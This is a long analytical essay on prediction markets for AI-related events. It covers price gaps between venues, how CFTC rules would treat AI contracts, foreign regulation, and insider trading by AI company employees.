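Comparing Polymarket's record before and after 2022 cannot show whether shutting Americans out made its prices less accurate, because it also replaced its automated market maker with an order book at around that time. Letting Americans back in would be a better test. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Polymarket was working with the CFTC to bring its main exchange back to the United States. If the exclusion did reduce accuracy, prices should improve once Americans can trade there legally, at least on questions where they know more than others.

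### Price gaps between separated venues

Traders can bring two venues' prices together only if they have accounts on both. In 2024 Americans could legally use Kalshi but not Polymarket, and Kalshi served mainly Americans, so few people could openly trade on both.

Gebele and Matthes measured how large such price gaps are. They collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten venues between 2018 and August 2025 and used language models to find contracts that paid out on the same event or on logically related ones. Human checks of samples suggested that few matches were wrong. Only about 6% of events had a match on another venue. Among the thousand most heavily traded matches, prices typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets. In many pairs, one venue stayed more expensive for almost the whole life of the contracts.

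The gap between Kalshi and Polymarket prices on the 2024 presidential race averaged about 3 cents before election night and reached 7 cents for sustained periods. The contracts differed slightly, which explains part of the gap. Polymarket paid out when the television networks called the race, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration in January.

Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader could bet on Trump at Polymarket and against him at Kalshi without risking the loss of both bets. But this made money only when a bet on Trump was cheaper at Polymarket. When it was cheaper at Kalshi, narrowing the gap required the opposite trade, which would have lost both bets if the networks had called the race for Trump and he had then not taken office.

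Buying both contracts also tied up money until 20 January. Together they cost 97 cents on 1 November and would have returned $1, an annual return of about 14%. That is a good return, but a trader would have wanted some of it to compensate for the risk of losing both bets and of trusting money to an offshore exchange.

Gebele and Matthes conclude that legal separation explains only part of the price gaps between venues. They attribute more of the gaps to differences in wording and settlement rules, which stop a position on one venue from cancelling a position on another, but they do not estimate how much each cause contributes. Their calculations also assume a trader who may legally use every venue, which is not true of traders who are geographically blocked. Their simulated trader always took the best-paying pair of equivalent contracts and earned 1,219% in 800 days, or about 19% on each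 of 15 trades. Profits that large should have attracted traders, but real traders may have been unable to use both venues, or the prices may have been good only for small stakes.

Gaps of this size hardly matter to someone who only wants a forecast, since even a 7-point error adds about 0.005 to the Brier score on average. The 94% of events without a match are a bigger concern, because there is no second price when their venue suspends trading or closes.

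### What an AI incident market would face

No published study appears to follow a market on AI incidents through an incident, so how one might behave has to be inferred from the football and Khamenei cases. Suppose a contract pays if an AI system causes a serious accident before the end of the year. The developer's staff and the people at the site would know first. A football data supplier has an observer at the ground who sees a goal at the same moment as the crowd, but an exchange has nobody inside an AI company, so it would probably suspend trading only after the best-informed people had time to bet.

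Market makers would allow for this long before any accident. If the chance of an accident is 5% and a market maker keeps 1,000 contracts on offer at 6 cents, it loses $940 when insiders hear of an accident and buy them all. Its expected loss is $47. The market maker earns about one cent per contract from casual buyers, so it must sell them 4,700 contracts to cover that loss. Many market makers would charge much more than 6 cents or stay away, so the price might be a poor forecast even in quiet months. Banning insiders would reduce the problem if the exchange could enforce the ban within those first hours.

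The suspension could also last much longer than in football, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether an AI system caused an accident, while a referee decides within minutes whether a goal counts. If trading continued, the price would reflect how traders expected the exchange to rule as well as what they thought had happened. If it stopped, the last price would date from before the news, and journalists might go on quoting it. The suspension might be the first public sign that something had gone wrong, or it might be a false alarm if the exchange had stopped trading only to clarify a rule.

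Closure is a greater danger for contracts that settle far in the future. Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best AI model would probably settle before a regulator could shut the venue, but for a contract on what AI can do by 2030, the venue has to stay open through years of lawsuits and changes of government. Traders who doubted that it would stay open would start guessing the final trading price rather than the outcome, as Sethi feared PredictIt's traders would do.

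Geographic blocking could matter more for AI markets than it did for election markets, because the people who know most about AI live close together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. If the state succeeded in blocking an exchange, it would exclude about one American in nine, but probably a much larger share of the people who could tell when a price in an AI market is wrong.

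## Which questions about AI may legally be traded?

People can trade on a question only if a venue lists it, and US exchanges such as Kalshi choose which questions to list. An exchange certifies to the CFTC that a new contract complies with the law, and trading can begin on the next business day. The CFTC can then remove the contract if it concerns certain violent, criminal or gaming-related subjects. The risk of removal is therefore high for contracts on AI catastrophes and low for contracts on AI policy and AI benchmarks.

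### The statute

Congress gave the CFTC this power in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. The power covers event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law. Lawyers call these the "enumerated activities". The CFTC may add similar activities by regulation but had added none by June 2026, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal behind its newest rule.

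The CFTC can prohibit a contract for being about war only if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. By contrast, Congress has banned contracts on films' box-office receipts outright. The CFTC approved them in June 2010, but the Dodd-Frank Act prohibited them a month later, and they never traded.

Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said in 2010 that it would stop people from profiting from devastating events and from gambling through futures markets. In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC, she argued more narrowly that contracts on specific terrorist acts, the assassination of named people and military operations should be illegal, but that contracts that help people manage real economic risks should not.

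Regulation 40.11, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 to apply the statute, is stricter than the statute itself. It forbids exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" an enumerated activity, and doesn't mention the public interest. According to a federal court document from October 2025, reprinted in the handbook *2026 Membership Book*, this is a general prohibition, followed by a review that catches contracts the exchanges listed anyway. The CFTC says it has always decided case by case, because an automatic ban would violate the statute.

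### What the CFTC tried to do about elections

In 2012 the CFTC blocked Nadex, a derivatives exchange, from listing contracts on the presidential election and on control of Congress. It reasoned that gaming means gambling, and that buying an election contract is much like betting on an election. It also found the contracts contrary to the public interest, because nobody could reliably use them to insure against an election's economic effects and because they could damage the integrity of elections.

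Kalshi filed its own contracts on control of Congress in June 2023, and the CFTC prohibited them in September. This time the agency added that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states ban betting on elections. It read "involve" broadly, to cover contracts about an activity listed in the statute and contracts connected to one in other ways.

The CFTC's 2023 order on election contracts defined gambling as staking something of value on a game, a contest or a contingent event. That definition also covers buying a contract on an AI benchmark. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC concedes that a definition based on wagering would cover every event contract.

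Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Jia Cobb, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that its contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. Cobb did not decide whether they were contrary to the public interest, so the ruling doesn't protect a contract that involves an enumerated activity. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the case in May 2025 after the change of administration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

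While the lawsuit was running, the CFTC proposed a much harsher rule in 2024 that would have treated all contracts involving an enumerated activity as contrary to the public interest, without examining each one. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026. It proposed a replacement on 10 June, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises, and approved the final rule on 4 December. The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 regulation applies until February 2027 at the earliest.

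### The tests for whether a contract involves a banned subject

The most important test is whether a contract "involves" an activity. Under the June proposal, it does only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict someone of securities fraud does not, because a conviction is a lawful act. Likewise, a contract on whether crude oil will close above $120 a barrel doesn't involve war, although wars move the oil price.

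The CFTC also defined terrorism as violent or destructive activity outside the United States that involves some coercion or intimidation and has some link to a political or social group or cause. The definition includes cyberterrorism, meaning attacks that cause substantial destruction or disruption by non-physical means. It leaves out attacks inside the United States only because they already count as unlawful activity.

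The CFTC also treats a contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if one of these could settle it, even if the event could also happen peacefully. Its example is a contract on whether a foreign leader will be "out of office" by a certain date, which involves assassination because the leader could be killed. An exchange could avoid this by excluding the violent route in the contract's wording, for instance by paying out only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death.

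Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei was of this kind, and the CFTC's suggested wording would have changed what its price meant. In the earlier example, he had a 7% chance of leaving office alive and a 30% chance of dying in office. If that 30% consisted entirely of violent deaths, the reworded contract would be worth 7 cents, although his total chance of leaving office was 37%. The new wording would have avoided the confusion over payment after his death, but readers using the price to judge whether he would stay in power would still have been misled.

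The final rule keeps the settlement test for "involve", according to the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). It also keeps the separate public-interest decision, so no subject is banned automatically. The June definition of terrorism and the wording test were in a new Appendix F. The final rule also adds an Appendix F, so both probably survive in some form, but CoinLab's summary of the rule, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), mentions neither.

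### Five AI contracts

The table applies the June tests to five hypothetical contracts. The answers are inferences from the CFTC's wording and examples, not CFTC rulings.

| The contract pays if | What settles it | Does it involve an enumerated activity? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model reaches a stated benchmark score | A published score | No |
| Congress passes a stated AI law | Enactment of the law | No |
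| An AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a power grid | The attack | Almost certainly |
| An AI incident kills at least 100 people | The deaths, whatever the cause | Yes, unless the wording excludes terrorism and war |
| A court finds an AI developer liable for harm | The judgment | No |

Gaming is the only category that a benchmark could fall under. The June proposal defines gaming as an activity that people typically do for recreation or to entertain others, that has rules, and whose measurable results depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. A benchmark has rules and measurable results, but companies don't run it for recreation or entertainment. Polymarket's contract on the best AI model depends on users' votes, so it is more like a contract on the Academy Awards, which the CFTC also considers outside gaming. A contract on an exhibition chess match between an AI model and a grandmaster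 would probably involve gaming, since the definition includes chess. It could still be allowed, because the CFTC is fairly favorable toward contracts on the overall result of a professional game.

Questions about whether AI laws will pass are the easiest case. The CFTC gives the enactment of laws as an example of a subject outside its special power. It also says businesses can use contracts on whether a bill will pass to protect themselves against policy changes they cannot insure against in ordinary financial markets.

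The grid attack is nearly as clear in the other direction. One of the CFTC's examples of terrorism is a cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission for more than 24 hours and that a US agency attributes to a state-sponsored or politically motivated attacker. The use of AI would not change that. An attack on an American grid would be unlawful activity whatever the motive. The doubtful case is an attack in which criminals shut down a foreign grid for ransom, since they may have no political aim and it may be unclear which US law they broke.

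Whether the contract on 100 deaths may be traded depends on its wording. A faulty AI system in a hospital or an aircraft could kill 100 people by accident, but so could a terrorist with AI-guided drones or an army with autonomous weapons. Because the contract would pay in all these cases, the CFTC would treat it as involving terrorism and war. An exchange could avoid this by paying only for accidental deaths in civilian use.

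Rewording the contract to cover only accidents leaves deliberate misuse out of its price. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 2%, the chance of a deliberate attack that kills as many people is 3%, and the two cannot happen in the same period. The reworded contract is worth 2 cents, but the full risk is 5%. Anyone who quotes the price as the risk of an AI catastrophe then understates that risk by more than half and omits the part that may worry them most.

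The wording test may also have a gap, because it covers terrorism, war and assassination but not unlawful activity, and the June definition of terrorism excludes attacks inside the United States. An exchange could therefore argue that the possibility of a domestic attack settling a contract doesn't count under the test. The CFTC would probably resist this reading because it defeats the test's purpose.

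A contract on a court judgment against an AI developer is allowed, even if the case arose from an attack, because the contract settles on the court's decision. The same reasoning applies to contracts on other official reactions. The CFTC says that a contract on tighter airport screening does not involve terrorism, so a contract on whether a government will order an AI model off the market after an attack should also be allowed. Kalshi's contract on a pause in AI research is allowed because it settles on the companies' decisions.

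Prices of contracts on official reactions give little information about the risk itself. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster this year is 4%. Congress has a 50% chance of passing a strict AI law if there is a disaster and a 10% chance if there is not. A contract that pays $1 if the law passes is then worth 0.04 × 50 + 0.96 × 10 = 11.6 cents. If the chance of disaster doubles to 8%, the price rises only to 13.2 cents, and a reader couldn't tell whether disaster had become more likely or Congress had become more willing to pass the law. Contracts on court judgments are worse in one respect, since the judgments may come years after the harm.

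A contract on the total cost of AI-enabled fraud in the United States in a year may be a better substitute than a contract on a law, because its price would track AI misuse more directly. It would involve unlawful activity but have a good chance of passing the public-interest test. It looks similar to contracts on crime rates in a general area over a long period, for which the CFTC makes an exception because they don't reward any specific crime and can help with insurance and economic planning.

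### How the CFTC judges the public interest

A contract that involves an enumerated activity can still be traded if the CFTC doesn't find it contrary to the public interest. Under the June proposal, the CFTC would weigh several factors, none of which decides the matter alone. It would consider how useful the contract is, such as for insuring against a risk or informing economic decisions through its price. It would also consider whether traders could easily manipulate the contract, whether its settlement rules are clear, whether it would encourage leaks of confidential information, and whether the exchange can police trading and resolve disputes.

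Under the usefulness factor, a contract is more likely to fail if the only people with real insight into the event may not legally trade, because the CFTC thinks the price will then reflect little more than guesses. The agency's examples are the location of a military attack, which only soldiers know, and a referee's decisions during a match.

This argument is strong for a planned attack but weaker for AI accidents. A company's staff know most about a model before its release. Afterwards, outside researchers can get some information, though incomplete, by testing the model, reading reports of earlier failures and seeing where hospitals or airlines are using it. The CFTC also says it will consider related contracts together, since price changes across a group can be informative even when a single price is not.

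For contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, the CFTC also considers national security and whether the contract gives someone a financial reason to commit or help with the act. It expects almost all of these contracts, and almost all contracts on specific federal crimes, to fail the test. The grid contract would therefore almost certainly fail, and the contract on 100 deaths would have a chance only if the exchange reworded it so that the test didn't apply.

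If demand for a contract is strong, a ban may push trading to offshore venues that the CFTC cannot supervise. Under the June proposal, this risk counts against a ban. This factor would help sports contracts far more than AI contracts, which attract too little money for many traders to follow them abroad.

### What happens during a review

The CFTC must begin its review within ten days of the contract's listing and finish within 90 days. CoinLab reports that both deadlines are in the final rule. The June proposal also set out the steps in between. CFTC staff explain their concerns by day 15, and the exchange may respond and offer to change the contract by day 30. Staff may recommend a decision by day 60, and the exchange may respond by day 70. If the CFTC has not issued a ban by day 90, the contract stays listed. Only the exchange can ask for or agree to an extension.

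Trading can continue while the CFTC reviews a contract. The CFTC may ask the exchange to suspend trading, but it acknowledges that the statute doesn't oblige the exchange to comply. Some contracts will therefore trade for about three months before the CFTC bans them and the exchange closes out traders' positions. A month-long contract could settle before the CFTC decides. Contracts on rare disasters usually need to run for a year or more to interest traders, so they are more likely to still be open if the CFTC bans them.

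A review makes research less profitable even if the regulator ends up allowing the contract. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents, a researcher correctly thinks the event has a 50% chance, and the review has an even chance of ending in a ban. If the exchange closed positions at 40 cents after a ban, the researcher's expected gain would be 5 cents per contract instead of 10. The ten-day limit keeps this problem brief for most contracts, because traders soon know whether there will be a review.

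### Why ban a contract on harm at all?

Some objections to these contracts are moral. The CFTC argues that nobody should profit from the possible assassination of another person. Many people would feel the same about a payout after an AI system kills 100 people. But other financial contracts pay out after disasters, and the CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance in 1992. An electricity company that bought a contract on a grid attack would be insuring itself against a loss. The moral objection applies better to speculators, who have no such loss to insure. But an exchange cannot easily admit companies seeking insurance without also admitting speculators, because speculators are often the ones selling it.

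A more practical objection is that a bet on harm gives someone a reason to cause it. The possible reward is large relative to the stake when the event is unlikely. For example, $850 buys 42,500 contracts at 2 cents each, which would gain $41,650 if the event happened, so a low cap on stakes doesn't remove the incentive.

The size of the market limits this incentive, though. Someone has to sell those 42,500 contracts and put up 98 cents for each, or $41,650. That is more than all the trading in Kalshi's contract on an AI research pause in its first fourteen months. A market that small is unlikely to tempt anyone to commit mass murder, though a terrorist who already had a plan might make some extra money from it. A market with tens of millions of dollars would create a larger incentive, but the same deep liquidity and large stakes would also make it the most likely to attract good research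 and produce an informative price.

The incentive argument seems more convincing for small incidents than for catastrophes. One employee or prankster could make a chatbot leak customer data, and a contract on such a leak might pay enough to be worth the trouble. The CFTC applies similar reasoning to sport, where it is more wary of contracts on a single pitch or foul than on final scores, because one player can decide a pitch or foul while a final score depends on many people. By analogy, a contract on the number of AI incidents in a year is harder to rig than a contract on one incident. The ban on violent subjects doesn't address this problem, so preventing manipulation of contracts on small AI incidents depends on the general rule that exchanges may not list contracts readily susceptible to manipulation.

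A trader can also profit from harm by failing to prevent it. If an engineer holds "yes" contracts on an AI accident and then discovers the fault that would cause it, the engineer would lose money by fixing it. Leaving the fault in place takes less malice than planning an attack and would be much harder to detect. The CFTC similarly says that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities rather than trade on it.

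The national security arguments concern false signals and leaks. The CFTC worries that people planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to make it look unlikely. They would lose that money if the attack succeeded, but it would cost very little to move the price in a market with $13,000 of liquidity, like Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill. The deception would matter only if the authorities relied on the price, which seems unlikely in so small a market. The leak argument is stronger, since foreign intelligence services could bribe officials for information and also trade on it.

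The harm done by banning a market depends on whether its price would have been accurate and whether anyone would have acted on it. An accurate warning of a grid attack could save many lives. But if the best-informed people can't trade and the market is tiny, as the CFTC expects, the warning probably wouldn't be accurate, and the ban would do little harm. The case for a ban is weaker for AI accidents, where outsiders know more and nobody is planning the event. The DEATH BETS Act, a bill before Congress, would ban contracts on terrorism, war and individual deaths, leaving the CFTC no discretion to weigh these differences.

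### Disputes with the states

CFTC approval doesn't settle whether people in every state may trade a contract. State regulators argue that many event contracts, especially on sports, are gambling and need a state licence. Gayed describes cease-and-desist orders from these regulators, followed by lawsuits. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* reports that by June 2026 the dispute involved more than a dozen states and had reached the federal appeals courts for the Third and Ninth Circuits. The article adds that the June proposal does not resolve the dispute.

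The CFTC argues that Congress gave it exclusive authority in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules. The Third Circuit supported this view in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty* (2026), writing that federal law gives the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts. In February 2026, the CFTC filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting Nadex against Nevada. It had banned Nadex's election contracts in 2012.

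The CFTC's authority depends largely on the legal definition of a swap, which includes contracts that pay out on an event with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Read literally, the definition would also cover an ordinary bet on a football match. Since the public may trade swaps only on registered exchanges, every sportsbook would then be breaking federal law. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CFTC published a rule that takes licensed sportsbooks out of the definition and proposed another that would add event contracts to it.

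A state that wins one of these lawsuits could shut out the whole exchange, including AI contracts that the lawsuits don't target, as Kalshi's pause in Utah suggests. The revised regulation may help the exchanges in court because it makes clear that a ban requires a specific finding. Under the 2011 wording, a state could argue that the CFTC's own rules already prohibit sports contracts, so federal law doesn't protect them.

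### Limits on advertising

On 3 December 2026, the day before it approved the final rule, the CFTC proposed restrictions on how exchanges attract ordinary customers. According to Gayed, the proposal would limit advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" trading bonuses, displays that look like a bookmaker's odds, and payment by credit card.

The proposal would mostly affect sports. In December 2025, sports contracts drew about $6 billion in trading from 1.55 million accounts, according to figures in the final rule that Gayed cites. But the proposal could also reduce the number of casual traders who move from sports to AI contracts. In Kyle's model, informed traders profit from casual ones, so fewer casual traders would mean less reason to do research. The loss might be small, since people who arrive for a free bonus may never look at a contract on AI regulation.

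### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Britain treats most of these contracts as betting. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include bets on whether anything will happen, so a licensed exchange such as Betfair can offer bets on elections and could offer them on AI. The Act has no list of violent subjects like the American one. Binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a financial price reaches a certain level, are treated separately, and the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, banned their sale to ordinary consumers in 2019.

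The EU has no single law on event contracts. Its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, temporarily banned the sale of binary options to ordinary investors in 2018, and national regulators then introduced their own bans. Bets on other events come under each country's gambling law. France's gambling regulator began examining Polymarket in November 2024, and Polymarket then blocked French residents from trading.

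Singapore makes it an offence to bet with an unlicensed operator, and its gambling regulator blocked access to Polymarket in January 2025. The French and Singaporean measures apply to the venue rather than the question, so a harmless contract on an AI benchmark becomes unavailable along with any contract on a terrorist attack.

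## What happens to AI prices if company insiders may not trade?

An exchange may list a contract on an AI model's release date, but its rules bar the people who know the date from trading it. The leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, so some employees know roughly what the next public models will be able to do. A smaller group knows the planned release dates, and a few people know when an internal test has gone badly wrong. Everyone else has to guess until the company makes an announcement, and it may never disclose a failed test.

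### Bets before OpenAI's launches

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes much larger bets on the launch of OpenAI's web browser that year, totaling $309,486, from 13 Polymarket accounts opened within 40 hours of the launch.

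The browser figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company that flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI contracts in 60 wallets. It based this on account age, trading history and bet size, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. These signs can't show who owns a wallet, and a new account might belong to an outsider who had heard a rumour. But at least one employee does seem to have traded, since OpenAI fired someone after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential company information on prediction markets. Its rules prohibit staff from using such information for personal gain. The Information reports that more companies are extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets.

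### Hanson's case for letting insiders trade

The economist Robin Hanson said of insiders, "You want them trading" (Fortune, 2026). A prediction market exists to produce an accurate price, and insiders have the information that would make it accurate. Hanson (2007) argues in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that such a market needs only enough traders to attract a few people who know something relevant. People who realise they are poorly informed tend to stay away, and those who don't realise it lose money and leave. He also cites evidence that markets on corporate sales forecast better than the companies' official estimates.

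Hanson's paper is more cautious than the quotation. It is mostly about share trading and the markets that companies run for their own staff. Hanson accepts that well-informed traders can hurt a company by driving away ordinary investors, revealing its secrets, or sabotaging it to profit from the damage. He prefers to let each company decide whether its insiders may trade.

Letting companies decide whether insiders may trade would not bring many AI insiders into the market, because OpenAI has already decided against allowing it and other companies seem to be doing the same. Hanson sees little reason for regulators to overrule companies, since he finds it hard to name a way their decisions harm anyone else. AI risk is a plausible exception. The public would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model and would benefit from an early warning, while leaked secrets would hurt the company. A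 company that weighs only its own interests will therefore allow less trading than would be best for everyone.

Hanson also supports a compromise in which insiders may trade if they announce each trade beforehand, perhaps an hour ahead. Suppose a release contract trades at 30 cents and an OpenAI engineer announces an order for 5,000 contracts. Other traders would take this as a sign that the release is on schedule, and might raise the price to 80 cents before the engineer could buy. The price would become more accurate, and nobody would sell to the engineer at too low a price. But few employees would bother to trade, because the engineer could make at most 20 cents per contract instead of 70 and would have to reveal a company secret publicly. The announcements would also have to be binding, or employees could announce purchases just to raise the value of contracts they already held.

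### The objections

Many people think it is unfair to bet against someone who already knows the answer. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a summary of their study of suspicious trading, describe insiders' profits as a transfer from ordinary traders to people with confidential information. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, reply that one side knows more in almost every trade, so a rule of equal information would also punish careful research. They add that insiders help some of the people they trade with. For example, someone who had already decided to sell at 10 cents does better if an insider's buying has raised the price to 12.

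This reply works better for shares, which people often sell because they need the money. Most people who trade event contracts do so because they think the price is wrong. When an insider's buying raises the price to 12 cents, some outsiders will sell only because that looks too high, and they are worse off than if the insider had not traded.

Insiders can also drive other traders away through adverse selection. Macey and Enriques think this matters less in prediction markets than in the stock market, where it makes raising money more expensive for companies. They argue that a casual bettor who leaves a prediction market loses only some entertainment, and that exchanges have good reason to deal with the problem because they earn fees from those customers. But they also cite an estimate that the crowd supplies about 70% of Polymarket's volume and that its losses pay for the work of skilled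 traders, which suggests that casual traders matter for accuracy.

A third group of objections concerns the employer, because the engineer's information belongs to the company and using it for private profit breaks a duty to keep it confidential. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 makes insider trading illegal when it involves such a breach, but doesn't require traders to have equal information. A researcher who works out from public evidence that a new model is close to release may trade on that conclusion, but an engineer who read the release date in an internal schedule may not.

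Insiders' trades can also reveal secrets to outsiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets. It points out that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and copy them, foreign militaries can spot them too. An AI company could likewise bring forward its own launch after seeing the price of a rival's release contract jump.

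Macey and Enriques think most such signals are the reason to have the market. The price of one contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from below 2% to above 70% in the hours before the announcement. They think the market worked as it should, and that the only problem was that the Norwegian institution failed to protect its secret. They make an exception for contracts on particular companies' plans, such as a merger, where a leak could do commercial damage, and an AI release is a plan of this kind.

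### Contracts that insiders can influence

Macey and Enriques take most seriously the objection that some traders can change the outcome. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if a trader can materially influence what determines its payout, either personally or through people they control. During an earnings call, the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange once read out every word that people had bet he would say. In July 2026 the CFTC penalised the former congressman George Santos for trading on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading messages about his plans. Santos did not need to steal information, because he could decide for himself whether to attend.

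Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to presume against listing such contracts. They compare these contracts with life insurance, which people may not buy on a stranger because they would profit from the stranger's death. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as stake caps, independent checks of the outcome and bans on trading by the people involved. Contracts with a useful purpose could also stay, such as those on the Federal Reserve's interest rates, which businesses can use to insure themselves.

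The table applies their test to five kinds of AI contract. The answers are inferences, because Macey and Enriques do not discuss these contracts.

| Contract | Can insiders influence the outcome? | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a named model by a certain date | Yes, its executives choose the date | Presumption against listing |
| A company pauses its AI research | Yes, its executives decide | Presumption against listing |
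| A named AI service leaks customer data | Yes, one engineer could cause it | Presumption against listing |
| A company's model leads a public ranking | Partly, since rivals also release models | Allowed, perhaps with a staff ban |
| Congress passes an AI law | Very little | Allowed |

Macey and Enriques's approach is generally friendly to informed traders, but it would remove the contracts that AI company staff know the most about. Contracts on release dates might survive, because they would consider leaving the decision to exchanges when manipulation could do no public harm, and delaying a chatbot by a week harms few people. Manipulating a contract on a research pause could do more harm, because an executive who had bet against a pause might keep working on a dangerous model.

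### The criminal cases

In April 2026, federal prosecutors brought the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. They charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with five felonies. Van Dyke had helped plan the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to Fortune, prosecutors allege that he used classified information to bet $33,000 on Polymarket that the raid would happen and cashed out about $400,000.

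In May, prosecutors and the CFTC filed cases against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. They allege that he used Google's internal systems to look up its unpublished "Year in Search" rankings of popular searches, then traded 23 related contracts with almost perfect accuracy and made about $1.2 million.

The Google case is the closest precedent for trading by an AI company employee, though its contracts weren't about AI models. Someone who has seen an unpublished benchmark score is in much the same position, because the result is already fixed and only the company knows it. Macey and Enriques think existing law handles such cases well, because the employee has taken information that belongs to the employer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) likewise argues that the law has fewer gaps than critics suggest.

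Mitts and Ofir are less confident. In a 2025 case about digital collectibles, a federal appeals court held that the fraud statutes protect confidential business information only if it has commercial value to the company. An AI company's release schedule probably has such value. It is less clear that the record of a failed safety test does, although it could be worth a lot to someone trading on an AI incident. Prosecutors could therefore find it easier to punish insiders who trade on product launches than those who trade on safety problems.

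### How exchanges find insiders

Exchanges do most of the policing themselves. In February 2026 the CFTC issued an advisory about two cases that Kalshi had already investigated and punished. One involved the YouTube streamer's video editor, who had traded about $4,000. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer then fired him, according to Fortune (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both changed their rules to bar politicians from contracts on their own races, athletes from contracts on their own leagues, and employees from contracts tied to their employers.

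Kalshi has since moved towards blocking insiders before they trade. Samuel and colleagues report that it introduced screening in March to keep politicians, athletes and referees out of markets related to them, and it began checking traders' employment in June. These measures haven't ended suspicious trading. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reported in October that the exchange was examining a few small bets on Katie Zacharia's appointment. Small bets are harder than large ones to distinguish from lucky guesses.

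The CFTC's November 2026 reporting rule makes exchanges collect traders' identities. This should make it easier to connect several accounts to one person, but a name doesn't show where someone works or who gave them a tip, so exchanges would need help from AI companies. The CFTC and Major League Baseball agreed in 2026 to share information for detecting suspicious trades, and an AI company could make a similar agreement. It could then tell the exchange whether the owner of a suspicious account worked there, without handing over a list of its staff.

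A trading ban is hard to enforce when the trader uses an anonymous wallet on an offshore exchange. Anyone can see the trades on Polymarket's public ledger, but the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that tracing the money often leads only to a company that holds funds for thousands of customers. Only investigators with the power to demand records can then identify the trader. A strict ban at Kalshi could therefore push AI insiders towards exchanges that cannot identify them.

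### Who makes prices accurate?

How much accuracy prices would lose under a ban depends on how much of it comes from insiders. In an April 2026 working paper, Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues studied every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading. They found that 3.14% of accounts do most of the price discovery, meaning that their trades push prices towards the eventual outcome.

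They identified these accounts with a sign-randomisation test, which Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. A computer replays an account's history 10,000 times. Each replay keeps the same events, prices, stakes and timing, but randomly chooses for each event whether the account bought or sold. If the account's real profit is higher than its profit in at least 95% of the replays, the test classes the account as skilled.

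Suppose a trader makes equal bets at 50 cents on ten unrelated events and gets nine right. Random choices do at least as well in about 1% of replays, so the test classes the trader as skilled. If the trader gets seven right, random choices do at least as well in 17% of replays, so the test classes the trader as lucky.

The skilled label seems to reflect more than luck. When the researchers split the events at random into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one set also looked skilled on the other. By luck alone, the figure should have been about 5%.

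The test cannot show how a trader knew the answer. A skilled account might belong to someone with a good statistical model of basketball or to someone with stolen documents. The test also does not measure skill at choosing the right event or moment, because the replays keep those the same.

The replay test also cannot identify an insider who trades on only one event. A single event has only two possible replays, the trader's real choice and its opposite, so a random choice matches even the most profitable bet half the time. The researchers therefore tested only accounts that had traded on at least ten events, which would exclude an AI engineer who bet only once, on a single launch.

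The researchers used separate criteria to find such people. They looked for accounts opened shortly before an event, used for large bets on that event alone, and then abandoned. The April version of their paper flagged 1,950 possible insiders. Macey and Enriques report that a June revision flagged only 967, which were active in 6% of markets and accounted for about 0.2% of the trading volume and 1.3% of the profits. The number halved in two months, so it depends heavily on the criteria. Nechepurenko adds that nobody knows how many of the flagged accounts belonged to insiders.

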